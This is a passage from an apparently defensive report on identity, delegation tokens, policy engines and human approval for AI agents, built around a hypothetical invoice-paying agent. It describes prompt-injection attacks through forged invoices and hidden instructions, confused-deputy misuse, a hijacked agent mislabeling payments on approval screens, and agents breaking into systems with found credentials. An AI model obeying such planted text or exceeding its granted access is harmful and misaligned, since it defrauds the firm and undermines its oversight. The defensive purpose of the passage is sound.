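When an agent impersonates the finance manager, the firm's log records "finance manager paid €48,000". Under delegation, the entry is "invoice agent paid €48,000 for finance manager", which is more accurate. Delegation also lets the firm set different rules for the two, such as allowing the manager to pay an unfamiliar account but refusing the same payment when her agent requests it.

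In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would attach a person's identity to an agent that does a task for one person, but not to one that does a job for the business. An agent that sorts every customer's support tickets does a job for the business, so he would run it under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes computer infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer, so each request would carry both the agent's identity and the engineer's, and the agent could do only what both are allowed to do. Thakker would let this agent propose changes, which would go through the same review as a human's before being applied.

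Requiring both the user and the agent to have permission for an action keeps a user with broad access from accidentally giving an agent the same access. Suppose a finance manager may pay invoices and read salaries, while the invoice agent may only pay invoices and read purchase orders. When the agent acts for her, it cannot open the salary file.

By Thakker's test, the overnight invoice agent does a job for the business and could act solely under its own identity, with the firm as its principal. The firm would then have to record separately who is accountable for the agent's payments. In the example below, the finance manager instead delegates part of her authority to the agent, because the firm attaches its payment limits to her role.

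### The invoice payment, step by step

The manager signs in during working hours to set up the grant. The firm's sign-in service records that the invoice agent may pay invoices that match a purchase order, up to €50,000 each, and only to accounts on file. The agent never receives her password. A token representing the grant stays in a protected store until the agent uses it in a run.

A forged €48,000 invoice arrives at three in the morning. It matches a genuine order, but it gives an account ending in 9020, while the supplier's account on file ends in 4471.

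The agent first proves its own identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for giving identities to running programs. Software that implements it examines the agent's program as it runs, checking details such as which package it came from and which system account started it. If these details match what the firm registered, the software issues a signed credential that names the agent and soon expires, so the agent has no lasting password to leak. However, the credential identifies only the program, and it would be the same even if the model had just read an invoice containing hidden instructions.

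In the exchange that RFC 8693 defines, the agent then presents the manager's grant and its own credential to the sign-in service and asks for a token that the payment system will accept. The service checks that both are valid and that the grant covers this agent. The new token names the manager as the subject (the party whose authority the agent is using) and names the agent in an "act" (actor) field.

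An ordinary OAuth token expresses permission through short labels such as "payments", which are too coarse for this purpose. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023, let a program ask for permission in detail, including an amount and a payee. In simplified form, the finished token looks like this:

```
{
  "issuer":    "firm's sign-in service",
  "audience":  "payment system",
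  "subject":   "finance manager",
  "act":       { "subject": "invoice agent" },
  "expires":   "03:05",
  "authorization_details": [{
      "type":    "single payment",
      "amount":  "EUR 48,000",
      "account": "ending 4471"
  }]
}
```

The sign-in service took the account number from the supplier's record, but the agent, working from the forged invoice, asks the payment system to send the money to a different account.

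| Check | Token | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Firm's sign-in service | Signature is valid | Pass |
| Audience | Payment system | Payment system | Pass |
| Expiry | 03:05 | 03:01 | Pass |
| Agent | Invoice agent | Invoice agent | Pass |
| Amount | €48,000 | €48,000 | Pass |
| Account | Ending 4471 | Ending 9020 | Refuse |

The payment system rejects the request and logs that the invoice agent, acting for the finance manager, tried to pay an account outside its authority. The money stays in the bank, and someone can investigate at nine o'clock.

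The protection depends on where the sign-in service got the account number. If it had copied the number from the agent's request, the token would have named the account ending in 9020, every check would have passed, and the fraudulent payment would have gone through with full documentation. A limit restrains an agent only if its values come from a source that neither the agent nor whoever wrote the material it read can alter. For the same reason, the agent must not have permission to edit suppliers' records.

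Narrow tokens also limit the loss when something else goes wrong. A one-hour token for any payment up to €50,000 would allow €180 million of payments at one a second, if the firm had enough money. The token above allows €48,000 to one supplier, provided the payment system records which single-use tokens it has already accepted. Limiting tokens in this way follows the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its task requires. Six national cybersecurity agencies, in a joint guide quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, tell organisations to limit permissions to the "exact resources, operations and timeframes needed".

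Least privilege is easier to apply to a payment than to research or programming. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes a government purchasing specialist whose agent summarises documents. The specialist can reach several collections, but the agent needs to read only one, and somebody has to know that before the run begins. If the documents refer to a contract stored elsewhere, the agent will either stop or ask for more access, and frequent requests bring back the approval fatigue the firm wanted to avoid.

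### Keeping the decision outside the model

The token records what the sign-in service authorised at 03:00. A policy engine running outside the model can also use facts that the token lacks. It could refuse a valid request because the firm has just frozen the supplier's account, because the firm paid an invoice with the same number last week, or because a running total has reached its limit. It can also hold a request for a person to review.

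Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. They call "default deny" for tool calls the most important design pattern for securing agents. It means the policy engine refuses any call that no rule allows. The opposite approach, listing forbidden actions, fails whenever an agent finds a method that nobody listed. They name two systems for writing such rules, Open Policy Agent and AWS's Cedar. They would send high-impact actions to a person however confident the model is, and let low-impact ones run without review if its confidence is high.

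The same guidance applies permissions to what an agent reads as well as to what it does. An agent working for a clerk should not receive a record that the clerk cannot open in the ordinary program. The search should filter out the record before it reaches the model, because a model that has the record may reveal it even when firmly instructed not to. The evidence against relying on instructions is fairly strong. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that one filing cites attacks that adapted to models' defences and got past them more than 90% of the time.

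A policy engine applies its rules consistently, which is a weakness when a rule is wrong. Default deny also blocks legitimate work until someone writes a rule allowing it, and staff under pressure may write very broad rules, as many Claude Code users did.

Organisations need the engine that decides permissions to work with programs from many suppliers. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, gives programs a standard way to ask an outside engine whether a party may take a given action on a given resource. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, relies on OAuth for permissions, but the SANS Institute points out that the protocol doesn't cover how to store the resulting credentials, when to replace them, or what rules should govern issuing them. A product can therefore follow the protocol and still give an agent far too much access.

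### Stolen tokens and credential proxies

Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. To prevent this, NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the agent's software signs each request with a secret key and the token works only with that key. A thief who copied the invoice agent's token from a log would also have to steal the key to use it.

An organisation can also use a proxy, a separate program that adds credentials to the agent's outgoing requests, so that the agent never holds them and cannot reveal them. In the strongest arrangement that Thakker describes, for each request the proxy checks the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for that request alone and adds it.

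He also lists ways this goes wrong. A vault on the same machine as the agent offers little protection. If every agent shares one credential behind the proxy, the receiving system's log won't show which one acted. And a proxy that adds credentials to any request will also add them to requests from a hijacked agent. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a program to use authority that the attacker lacks. The proxy therefore needs its own rules about which agent may send what, and where.

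Short token lifetimes help with revocation, the withdrawal of access. If the payment system checks only a token's signature and expiry time, a five-minute token can keep working for up to five minutes after the firm disables the agent. The payment system could instead check every request with the sign-in service, which stops the agent at once but makes payments depend on that service being available. The extra check is worthwhile for payments, but probably not for looking up a delivery address.

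### When agents delegate to other agents

Suppose the invoice agent hands the payment to a specialised payment agent. The second agent makes another exchange at the sign-in service, and the new token records both of them:

```
"subject": "finance manager",
"act": { "subject": "payment agent",
         "act": { "subject": "invoice agent" } }
```

The outer name is the current actor, and the inner one is the agent that came before it. RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor; earlier actors are listed for information. The payment system can rely on the issuer's signature, the manager's name, the payment agent's name and the limits on amount and account. It should not allow a payment just because the token lists the trusted invoice agent as an earlier actor.

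This caution makes sense because the receiving system has no separate proof from the earlier agents. It has only the issuer's account of what happened, which is useful to an auditor but no more reliable than the issuer's records. The history can also be incomplete. If the invoice agent gave its token to the payment agent, there would be no second exchange, and the record would omit the agent that made the payment. DPoP makes sharing a token this way harder because the payment agent would lack the invoice agent's key.

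Each time an agent hands a task to another agent, it should pass on less authority than it has. A fraud-scoring agent, for example, only needs to read one invoice, so its token should not permit payments. RFC 8693 defines the format for exchanging tokens but lets the issuer decide how much authority to pass on, so a badly configured sign-in service can issue overly broad tokens that still follow the standard.

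Another difficulty, raised in Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, is that an agent may act for several principals within one task. The token described above can name only one subject. If an agent paid invoices for two subsidiaries in a single run, it would need one token for each, and its software would have to keep the tokens separate.

The IETF's proposed transaction tokens address a different weakness, inside the organisation's own systems. A single payment may pass through a dozen internal programs, and each may accept whatever the previous one sends without checking it. At the start, a central service signs a token containing the essential facts, including who made the request, what it was for, the amount and the account. Every later program receives the same token. If a compromised program changed €480 to €48,000 in its own message, the amount would no longer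 match the token.

Transaction tokens help only if later programs check the request against the token and all trust the same service. They also don't show what an agent meant, so the data company's misleading reply that an account is valid would get through even if every signature in the chain were correct.

In its August 2026 post, NIST still described transaction tokens as work in progress and called two related IETF efforts "emerging". One, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), is about identifying programs that run across several systems. The other, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, would base access to another application on an employee's existing company sign-in, so the employer could decide centrally which connections to allow. The IETF can change or abandon a draft, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed. A buyer whose supplier claims to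 support one of these drafts should ask which version it supports and whether its implementation works with other companies' products.

South's 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation similarly finds that existing standards can handle an agent working within one organisation but become inadequate when authority passes through several agents or crosses organisations. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place. Some of the gap therefore comes from unfinished standards, but much of it exists because few companies have adopted the finished ones for agents.

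### NIST's work from February to October 2026

American agencies and many companies build their security rules on NIST's publications, even though those publications do not bind most companies. NIST began by asking, in the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues, how organisations should identify agents, limit and delegate their authority, record what they do, and trace the data that influenced them. Besides OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, Booth and colleagues considered SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, and NGAC, a standard for detailed access rules that can change in response to events.

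Two of the paper's questions are especially hard. The first is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its job will require. The second is how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. Anthropic's hypothetical agent that works out salaries from budgets and offer letters is an example of the second problem, and a token that authorises one document at a time does not help there.

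NIST received around 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said standards are normally more mature when NIST's cybersecurity centre starts this kind of project. Respondents disagreed about whether to extend or replace existing standards, and more favoured extending them.

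The August post described what organisations were doing in the meantime. Most of the problems are decades old.

| Practice | Problem | NIST's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent a person's password | Nobody can prove who acted | A separate identity for the agent, tied to the person or system operating it |
| Lasting keys and tokens | Anyone who finds one can use it, and people leave them in files and logs | Short-lived, narrow tokens that work with one receiving system |
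| Broad permissions | The agent may reach tools and data that nobody intended it to use | Detailed authorisation that matches the task |
| Running the agent in a person's account on their own computer | The agent has all the person's access and appears as that person | A sandbox, or other software that confines the agent |

The post also warned against asking people to approve too many requests for access. It described a less familiar danger in the Model Context Protocol, which lets software ask the user for more information during a task and could be used to ask for a password. An employee could then type in her password even though her organisation had replaced shared logins with delegated tokens. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information.

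FedScoop reports that in September NIST's centre outlined a demonstration with agents that help develop and operate software, and that NIST issued guidance on protecting tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out the ten design tenets. NIST's documents from this period call AI "super intelligence" because a September executive order required federal agencies to use the term.

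### The ten design tenets

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses the ten tenets into a shorter set of requirements. These requirements cover agents that businesses and consumers use, and organisations are to apply them in proportion to the risk.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Each agent has an accountable identity of its own | The agent stops signing in as the manager |
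| The identity leads back to whoever launched the agent | The firm can find the employee who put it into service |
| Delegation is explicit | The token names both the manager and the agent |
| Access is minimal | The agent can pay one account one amount and cannot edit suppliers' records |
| Access is temporary and revocable | The token expires at 03:05, and the firm can cut the agent off earlier |
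| Policy is separate from the agent's reasoning | Nothing the model reads or decides can change the payment rules |
| Access decisions are deterministic | The same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer |
| People take part when the stakes rise | A first payment to a new account waits for the manager |
| The record is tamper-evident, and the agent cannot alter it | The payment system keeps the log, and any later change to it is detectable |

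According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy attack requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions together. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details and then pay. Delegation identifies the requester to the receiving system as an agent, not the manager. Least privilege means the agent has no right to change the details. Separate policy prevents the text of the invoice from granting that right, and a deterministic decision prevents the attacker from succeeding by rephrasing the instruction until a model approves it.

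Traceability takes continuing effort. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, describes identities that remain after their agents are gone, and credentials that go unused until an attacker finds them. He also describes "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its permissions stay the same. If the firm's vendor replaces the model behind the invoice agent, the agent may keep its name, credential and €50,000 limit even though nobody has tested the new model. A firm could avoid this by making permissions expire whenever the model or its tools change.

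NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The gaps are probably smallest inside a single company. According to the August post, organisations can already issue tokens that grant narrow permissions, expire quickly and work with only one receiving system. Passing authority reliably along a chain of agents still depends partly on draft specifications, and methods for identifying consumers' agents are at an early stage.

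Practice seems to lag well behind the standards. Zuplo cites an analysis by Kiteworks, a security company, in which 63% of organisations could not enforce limits on what agents use their access for, and 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Both companies sell products in this market, and Zuplo advises readers to treat the figures with caution.

The tenets are design goals, so they do not show how much fraud or damage a compliant system would prevent. NIST plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, then a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory. These should show whether the parts work together, but they will provide less evidence about whether an ordinary company can maintain the systems after the engineers leave.

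### What a valid token leaves open

An agent with a valid token can still take an unwise action. If the supplier sends a genuine invoice twice by mistake, the account and amount are right both times, and the sign-in service could issue a valid token for each payment. A policy engine might catch the repeated invoice number. If half the goods arrived broken, the firm should dispute the bill, but the engine would not detect this unless someone had recorded the damage in a system it can read.

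It also does not show that nobody misled the agent. The checks in the forged invoice case did not detect the deception and worked only because it led to a forbidden account. They would not stop a criminal who persuaded the agent to do something permitted. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in its invoice telling the agent to pay early and skip the comparison with the delivery note. The right agent would then pay an account on file, under the right authority. Thakker notes that, more generally, neither short-lived credentials nor proxies stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

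The principal's purpose is even harder to verify. The manager lets the agent read supplier contracts so that it can check prices on invoices. If the agent reads the same contracts to answer a rival supplier's email about what competitors charge, it is still permitted to read them. A token could include a field that states the purpose, but the contract database receives only a request for a contract and cannot check how the agent will use it. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Any such statement would come from the agent, and a misled agent could unknowingly report the wrong intent. Limiting what the agent can do next is more dependable, for instance by blocking its emails to outside addresses once it has opened a contract.

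Even tight limits work only if the agent can't get around them. NIST warns that an agent may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential while pursuing its goal, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An agent that found an administrator's password in a shared folder could bypass the €48,000 token. Removing such credentials is tedious and has little to do with AI, but for many companies it is probably the most useful first step.

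### Agents from outside the organisation

The hypothetical firm can inspect its own agent's program and choose its permissions, but it can't do either with a supplier's agent. For this reason, the first phase in NIST's concept paper excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, although the project later took on consumer uses and the tenets cover them.

Suppose the supplier's agent sends a signed message saying the supplier has changed banks. If the two companies have already exchanged keys, the firm can verify that the message came from the supplier's systems. It cannot tell whether an employee asked for the change, whether that employee had the authority, or whether a criminal had taken over the agent. A token that names a person at the supplier is only as reliable as the supplier's sign-in service. The firm should accept the token as evidence of where the message came from and check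 the new account by telephone.

Consumers' agents are harder to verify, because the business often has no prior relationship with whoever runs the agent. If a customer gives an agent her password, a shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords), is exploring agent credentials tied to the user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy. That seems right, since customers who found a shop's delegation process awkward would probably give their agents their passwords instead.

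When an unknown agent causes damage, the victim may have only its own records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the receiving system's log is the independent evidence, while an agent's own account is a claim. It advises keeping these logs longer than many incidents take to surface. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had six days to examine its records of the first breach and would already have lost those from the start of the second.

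## Proving that a person approved a particular action

Suppose the hypothetical firm gives its invoice agent a separate identity and holds every first payment to a new account until the finance manager approves it. The log now names the agent correctly. But an entry reading "approved by finance manager" could mean that she checked the bank details, that she clicked without looking, or that a colleague used her unlocked laptop. To find out which, an auditor needs evidence of who gave the approval and what that person checked.

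### Five claims behind a green tick

Approval systems often report success with a single green tick. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky warns that organisations may have trouble reconstructing an incident if they merge different records into one indicator. A tick beside a payment can combine five separate claims: that the right person was present, saw its terms, agreed to them, had authority to agree, and understood them.

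Digital signatures provide cryptographic evidence for these claims. The manager's phone or security key stores a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a signature for a particular text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, this key signed this text and nobody has changed the text since. Any further conclusion, including that the manager approved the action, has to be inferred from how the firm issued the key and the circumstances of the signing.

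| Claim | What cryptography can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The right person was present | The key registered to that person made the signature | Who was holding the device |
| The person saw these terms | The signature covers these terms | Whether the screen displayed them accurately |
| The person agreed to them | Someone completed the signing step for these terms | Whether that was deliberate and free |
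| The person had authority | The firm's signed records give the signer this role and limit | Whether the records are right |
| The person understood them | Nothing | What the person was thinking |

Products can easily overstate their evidence that a person was present. Gervais points out in *What proof of human presence must mean* that WebAuthn, the web standard for signing in with passkeys, counts an interaction such as a touch on the device as "user presence". A separate result, "user verification", covers a PIN, password or biometric check, but does not by itself show which one the person used. Neither result shows whether a living person was in front of a camera. Liveness detection is meant to check that, and it has to resist both a mask held up to the camera and a prepared video fed into the software in place of the camera's output.

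Proving that a person was present does not prove that they agreed to an action. A phone's front-facing camera can capture a face during ordinary use, so NIST's digital identity guidelines require an explicit step, such as tapping a button, for this kind of face check. The tap shows that the person meant to authenticate but, as Gervais notes, not that they approved a specific business action.

### A bound approval, step by step

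A bound approval is valid only for the terms the person approved. Suppose a genuine supplier changes banks and sends an invoice for €12,000 with a new account ending in 6138. The firm has never paid this account, so its system holds the payment.

1. **Fix the terms.** The payment system writes out the supplier, account, amount and invoice number in a standard format. The format matters because software would treat "€12,000" and "EUR 12000.00" as different texts.
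2. **Display them.** A program that the agent does not control shows the manager these terms. She telephones the supplier, using the number in the firm's records, and confirms the new account.
3. **Authenticate the person.** At 10:02 she connects her security key and enters its PIN.
4. **Sign a digest.** Software reduces the terms, an expiry time of 10:07 and a single-use number to a digest, a short string calculated by a public formula. Her key signs the digest.
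5. **Compare at execution.** Before any money moves, the payment system recalculates the digest from the payment it is about to make and checks the signature against it.
6. **Store the record.** The system keeps the terms, the signature and the outcome where the agent cannot alter them.

Let *T* be the approved terms, *E* the expiry time, *N* the single-use number and *H* the digest formula. The manager uses their key to sign *d* = *H*(*T*, *E*, *N*). At execution, the payment system takes the terms of the requested payment, *T′*, and calculates *d′* = *H*(*T′*, *E*, *N*). It pays only if the signature is valid for *d′*, the time is before *E*, and nobody has used *N*. SHA-256, a widely used digest formula, produces digests of 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

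At 10:03 the agent reads a forged email that supposedly corrects the supplier's bank details. It then sends the payment system a request to transfer the money to an account ending in 9020. The digests below are invented and shortened.

```
approved   EUR 12,000   account ending 6138   digest 7c1e...
requested  EUR 12,000   account ending 9020   digest e09b...
```

The manager's signature is valid for the first digest but not the second, so the payment system refuses the request without having to recognise the email as a fraud. A request for the right account at 10:15 would also fail, because the approval has expired. A second payment at 10:04 would fail because the first one used up the number. The payment system has to mark the number as used in the same operation that releases the money, or two requests arriving together might both succeed.

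The protection works only if the criminal changes the details after the payment system has fixed the terms. If the forged details had arrived before then, at nine o'clock, the manager would have seen the account ending in 9020, and if she had still signed, every later check would have passed. Software can catch any change to the signed terms after approval, but only the manager or an earlier check can catch an account number that was wrong from the start.

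An exact match is too strict for some work. Tsipursky gives the example of a procurement employee who approves a supplier, a quantity and a maximum price for replacement machinery. The agent then finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. Those changes should void the approval, but a slightly lower price should not. The signed terms can therefore include a price limit, and the purchasing system can check that the final price falls below it. Gervais would reject any other change unless the approval explicitly allowed it.

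Tsipursky wants the stored record to identify the agent, the authority it had, the person who decided, the version of the terms shown on the screen and the result. Gervais adds that the record should distinguish a fresh confirmation from an action that went ahead under an earlier policy. Both may be legitimate, but if the firm logged both as "human-approved", it would repeat its original error of recording a sleeping manager as the approver.

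### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

European payment law already ties approvals to specific terms. The rule, known as dynamic linking, is in Article 5 of the regulation on customer authentication under PSD2, the EU's second payment services directive. As Gervais summarises it, the article applies to remote electronic payments within the regulation's scope. The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either one invalidates the code. If a customer approves a payment of €80 to a bookshop, the code for that payment will not authorise €800 to the shop or €80 to anyone else.

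Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), takes a related approach to online checkouts. The browser displays the payment details, and the party checking the signature verifies that the signed details match the transaction it expects. The draft considers the case of a dishonest merchant that gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser.

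Neither set of rules was written for agents, but the comparison works whether a person or a program assembled the payment. It is harder to apply to other actions because, while every payment has an amount and a payee, deleting a database or granting an administrator's role has no such standard terms. Someone must therefore decide what the signature should cover for each type of action. Dynamic linking also does not protect a payer whom a criminal deceived before the approval, because the code will then be specific to the criminal's account.

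### Approval on a separate device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an OpenID Foundation standard for asking a person's permission on a device other than the one where the request began. The agent's software uses the sign-in service to send a request to a named person's phone, and receives a token only if the person accepts there. The approver can be away from her desk, and an agent that has taken over her laptop does not control the phone.

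Yubico, which makes YubiKey hardware security keys, has built a proposal around CIBA with IBM and Auth0, a seller of sign-in software. Yubico and Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, describe a design in which an IBM agent proposes actions and a policy engine lets routine ones proceed. If an action is risky, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the decision-maker a request with details, and the decision-maker approves it by tapping a YubiKey.

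The sample request, "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", gives the amount and the payee's name but omits the account number, the one detail that would have exposed the forged invoice. CIBA can carry better details, but whoever sets it up decides which ones to include.

Getting a yes to a request also does not limit what happens next. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF but not endorsed by it, classes CIBA as approval at the authentication layer and proposes a receipt for the action itself. Anyone could check the receipt offline, each receipt would work exactly once, and nobody could approve an action they had initiated. The draft's author used software to check these rules in a formal model of the protocol. Such a check can find contradictions in the design but not mistakes in how a company sets it up.

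Programs also need a standard way to detect that an approval is missing. In June 2026 an OpenID Foundation working group adopted a draft for cases where a policy engine cannot authorise an action until something else, such as an approval, has happened (OpenID Foundation, 2026). For the invoice agent, this would replace a flat refusal with a request to the finance manager.

### Hardware keys

Yubico argues for hardware security keys because someone has to tap the key by hand, which a remote attacker cannot do. An agent, by contrast, can type a stolen password or copy a code from a text message it can read. According to Yubico and Kaul, the tap shows that the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, and prevents anyone from replaying the approval.

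The claim about remote attackers is strong, but the claim about identity needs more support. A touch shows only that somebody touched the key, and that could be a colleague who knows the PIN. YubiKeys also have no screen, so the person has to trust a phone or computer to show what the key is about to sign.

Using a key to sign in also differs from using it to sign terms. In an ordinary sign-in, the key signs a random challenge from the service that is unrelated to the payment. According to Yubico's *Code and connections*, developers at a Yubico event noticed this difference, and several built prototypes in which a person had to tap the key before an agent could move money or modify a database. The prototypes used a feature that signs a digest of the developer's choosing. Yubico offers this feature only as a preview because the web standard behind it is still emerging.

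A signature is useless unless a system requires it. Albert Biketi, Yubico's chief product and technology officer, describes a hardware check on its own as "a signature with no enforcement point". To address this, Yubico (2026) announced a partnership in March with Delinea, an access-control company. Delinea's software would enforce the permission while the agent runs, and a token backed by the YubiKey would show that a person had granted it.

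### iProov's accountability vacuum and its specification

iProov sells software that checks faces and tests for liveness. In an article in March 2026, its founder, Andrew Bud, argued that every organisation that deploys agents is creating an "accountability vacuum". In iProov (2026)'s version of the argument, passkeys, one-time codes and push notifications all assume that a person is at the other end. They verify identity and permission but not intent, so an agent with valid credentials can commit a company to something that nobody there decided on.

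Bud says that three things close the gap:

- the right person, whose role gives them authority over this kind of decision
- full information, enough for a genuine decision and not a one-click approval
- an attributable record, with a timestamp and a link to a verified identity

The argument is persuasive about evidence but overstates the problem of responsibility. American law usually binds the business that uses an agent, so the other party to a contract usually has someone to pursue. There is often no proof, however, of which person inside the business made the decision, if anyone did. Bud's requirements would supply much of that proof. They do not require that the person have time to decide or be free from pressure to approve, though he warns about approval fatigue.

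On 17 September 2026, iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) for others to criticise and use. It describes HAPS as experimental, and the sample code is only partial. Under HAPS, an organisation decides which actions need approval. The software pauses each of these actions, shows the person what the agent wants to do, obtains proof that the person is present and approves, and checks that the proof matches the action before letting the action proceed. HAPS does not prescribe the type of proof, so an organisation could use either a hardware key or a face scan.

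A commercial service from iProov followed on 22 October. It works with Cerbos, a policy engine, and agentgateway, a program that sits between agents and their tools. When a Cerbos rule calls for approval, the service shows a named approver the exact action, checks that person's face and issues a signed, single-use credential. According to iProov, changing any detail, such as the amount or destination of a payment, invalidates the credential. This check would therefore also stop the invoice payment redirected to the account ending in 9020.

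Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* says that HAPS binds "a provider's assertion of human presence and approval" to an action, which is a more exact description than iProov's advertising gives. The payment system can verify that iProov vouched for the manager, but it cannot verify for itself that her face was real. An agent might pass the face check if it could feed a convincing video to the software, even though, as Bud says, agents "will never have faces". iProov's technology is meant to detect this, but the company's announcement of the service cites no independent tests of how well it does so.

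### Oracle's plans

At its annual conference in October 2026, the database and business software company Oracle described biometric checks for people who approve an agent's sensitive actions, such as releasing a payment or changing access permissions. Oracle says the checks verify the approver's identity and presence. ASCII.jp's *オラクルが示す「AIの信頼」への回答* (2026) reports that chief executive Clay Magouyrk said they are meant to stop an AI from posing as a human and completing approvals it has no right to give.

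This would have helped when the invoice agent signed in as the manager at three in the morning while she slept, since the agent could not easily have passed a scan of her face. It might not have stopped the redirected payment. Oracle's announcement does not mention tying an approval to exact terms, and Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* notes that applications still have to connect the identity check to the requested operation. If the firm's payment software did not do so, the manager's face scan could approve a payment to whatever account number the agent sent next. Oracle also says its plans may change, so a buyer should ask to see this connection working.

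### Signed purchase mandates

Shoppers often want an agent to buy something later, when they are not there to approve it. A purchase mandate is a signed record of what the agent may buy. When Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol in 2025, it described one mandate for a particular basket at a set price and another that sets conditions in advance. A person who signs for a basket gives a bound approval much like the finance manager's. Someone who signs for "concert tickets under €100 each" approves a range of purchases, and the agent chooses among them.

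Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. According to the FIDO Alliance, it puts the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction into one tamper-resistant record after a biometric step. Google and Mastercard have contributed their designs to the alliance, where a group chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard will develop specifications for payments made by agents.

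With such a record, a bank can compare the purchase with the instructions, which settles a dispute about a €140 ticket but not one about quality. A signature on "book a good hotel in New York" would prove that the customer gave the instruction but wouldn't show whether the room was good. According to Biometric Update, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a FIDO conference that regulation will be needed alongside these protocols. For now, she said, credit card rules provide the legal protection against agents' fraudulent purchases.

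### Who is making the case

Much of the case for proving human approval comes from companies that sell identity checks. Biometric Update's *Agentic authorization emerges as biometrics’ next killer use case* describes a crowded market that includes face checks, fingerprint cards and proof-of-personhood credentials. Persona, one of these companies, told NIST that a verified human or organisation should sponsor every agent. Wilkinson (2026), in *Our comments to NIST*, acknowledges the company's "direct interest" in the outcome.

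Sellers tend to point out weaknesses in each other's products. A Yubico product manager writes in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that criminals intercept push notifications and use deepfakes to get past face and voice checks on phones. iProov's Bud objects that hardware-backed sign-in relies on the assumption that a human is involved and doesn't verify intent. Both criticisms have some merit, but neither company has shown by experiment that its own method leads to fewer wrong approvals.

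EU law and the W3C's draft both bind an approval to its terms for ordinary payments, so the case for doing so does not depend on these companies. A face check is worth the expense where the likely failure is an impostor or an agent using someone's login, but it adds little where an authorized manager approves the wrong account.

### Actions that do not fit on a screen

A payment fits on one screen, but a week of research or a rewrite of a large program does not. A digest can bind a person's signature to the exact text of 5,000 lines of code as easily as to one account number, but she would still not know what was in the code she signed.

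It is best to ask for approval at a point where the terms are short. A coding agent can work in a temporary copy, and a person can approve the release of the finished version after tests and colleagues have checked it. The digest then ensures that the released version is the one that was checked, which is useful even if the approver did not read every line. Where no such point exists, the person can sign limits, such as which folders the agent may change and until when. The record should then call this a delegation, because nobody approved the particular actions.

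### Screens that the agent writes

An approval screen is only as trustworthy as the program that fills it in. HARP, an open-source project for authorising coding agents, warns that developers click "approve" inside the same editing program that the agent controls. Asking for approval on a separate phone solves only part of the problem, because in CIBA the program that asks for approval can also supply the description. A hijacked agent could therefore describe a payment to a criminal as a refund to a customer.

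Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) explains a draft in which the payment system, rather than the agent, describes the action to be approved. When the agent requests a payment, the payment system replies with a signed description of what needs approval. The agent can pass this on but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. After the sign-in service issues a token for those details, the agent repeats the request, and the payment system checks that the token covers the operation it described.

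Signing a description of the action protects well against an agent that lies to the user, provided that the screen shows the signed description and not the agent's summary of it. Some products may not specify which of the two the user sees. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, in x401, a system from the identity company Proof, the agent presents the requested action to the user, and a protected key then signs evidence of the approved terms. A business that relies on that evidence should ask which program displays the approval screen.

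### Whether people notice altered terms

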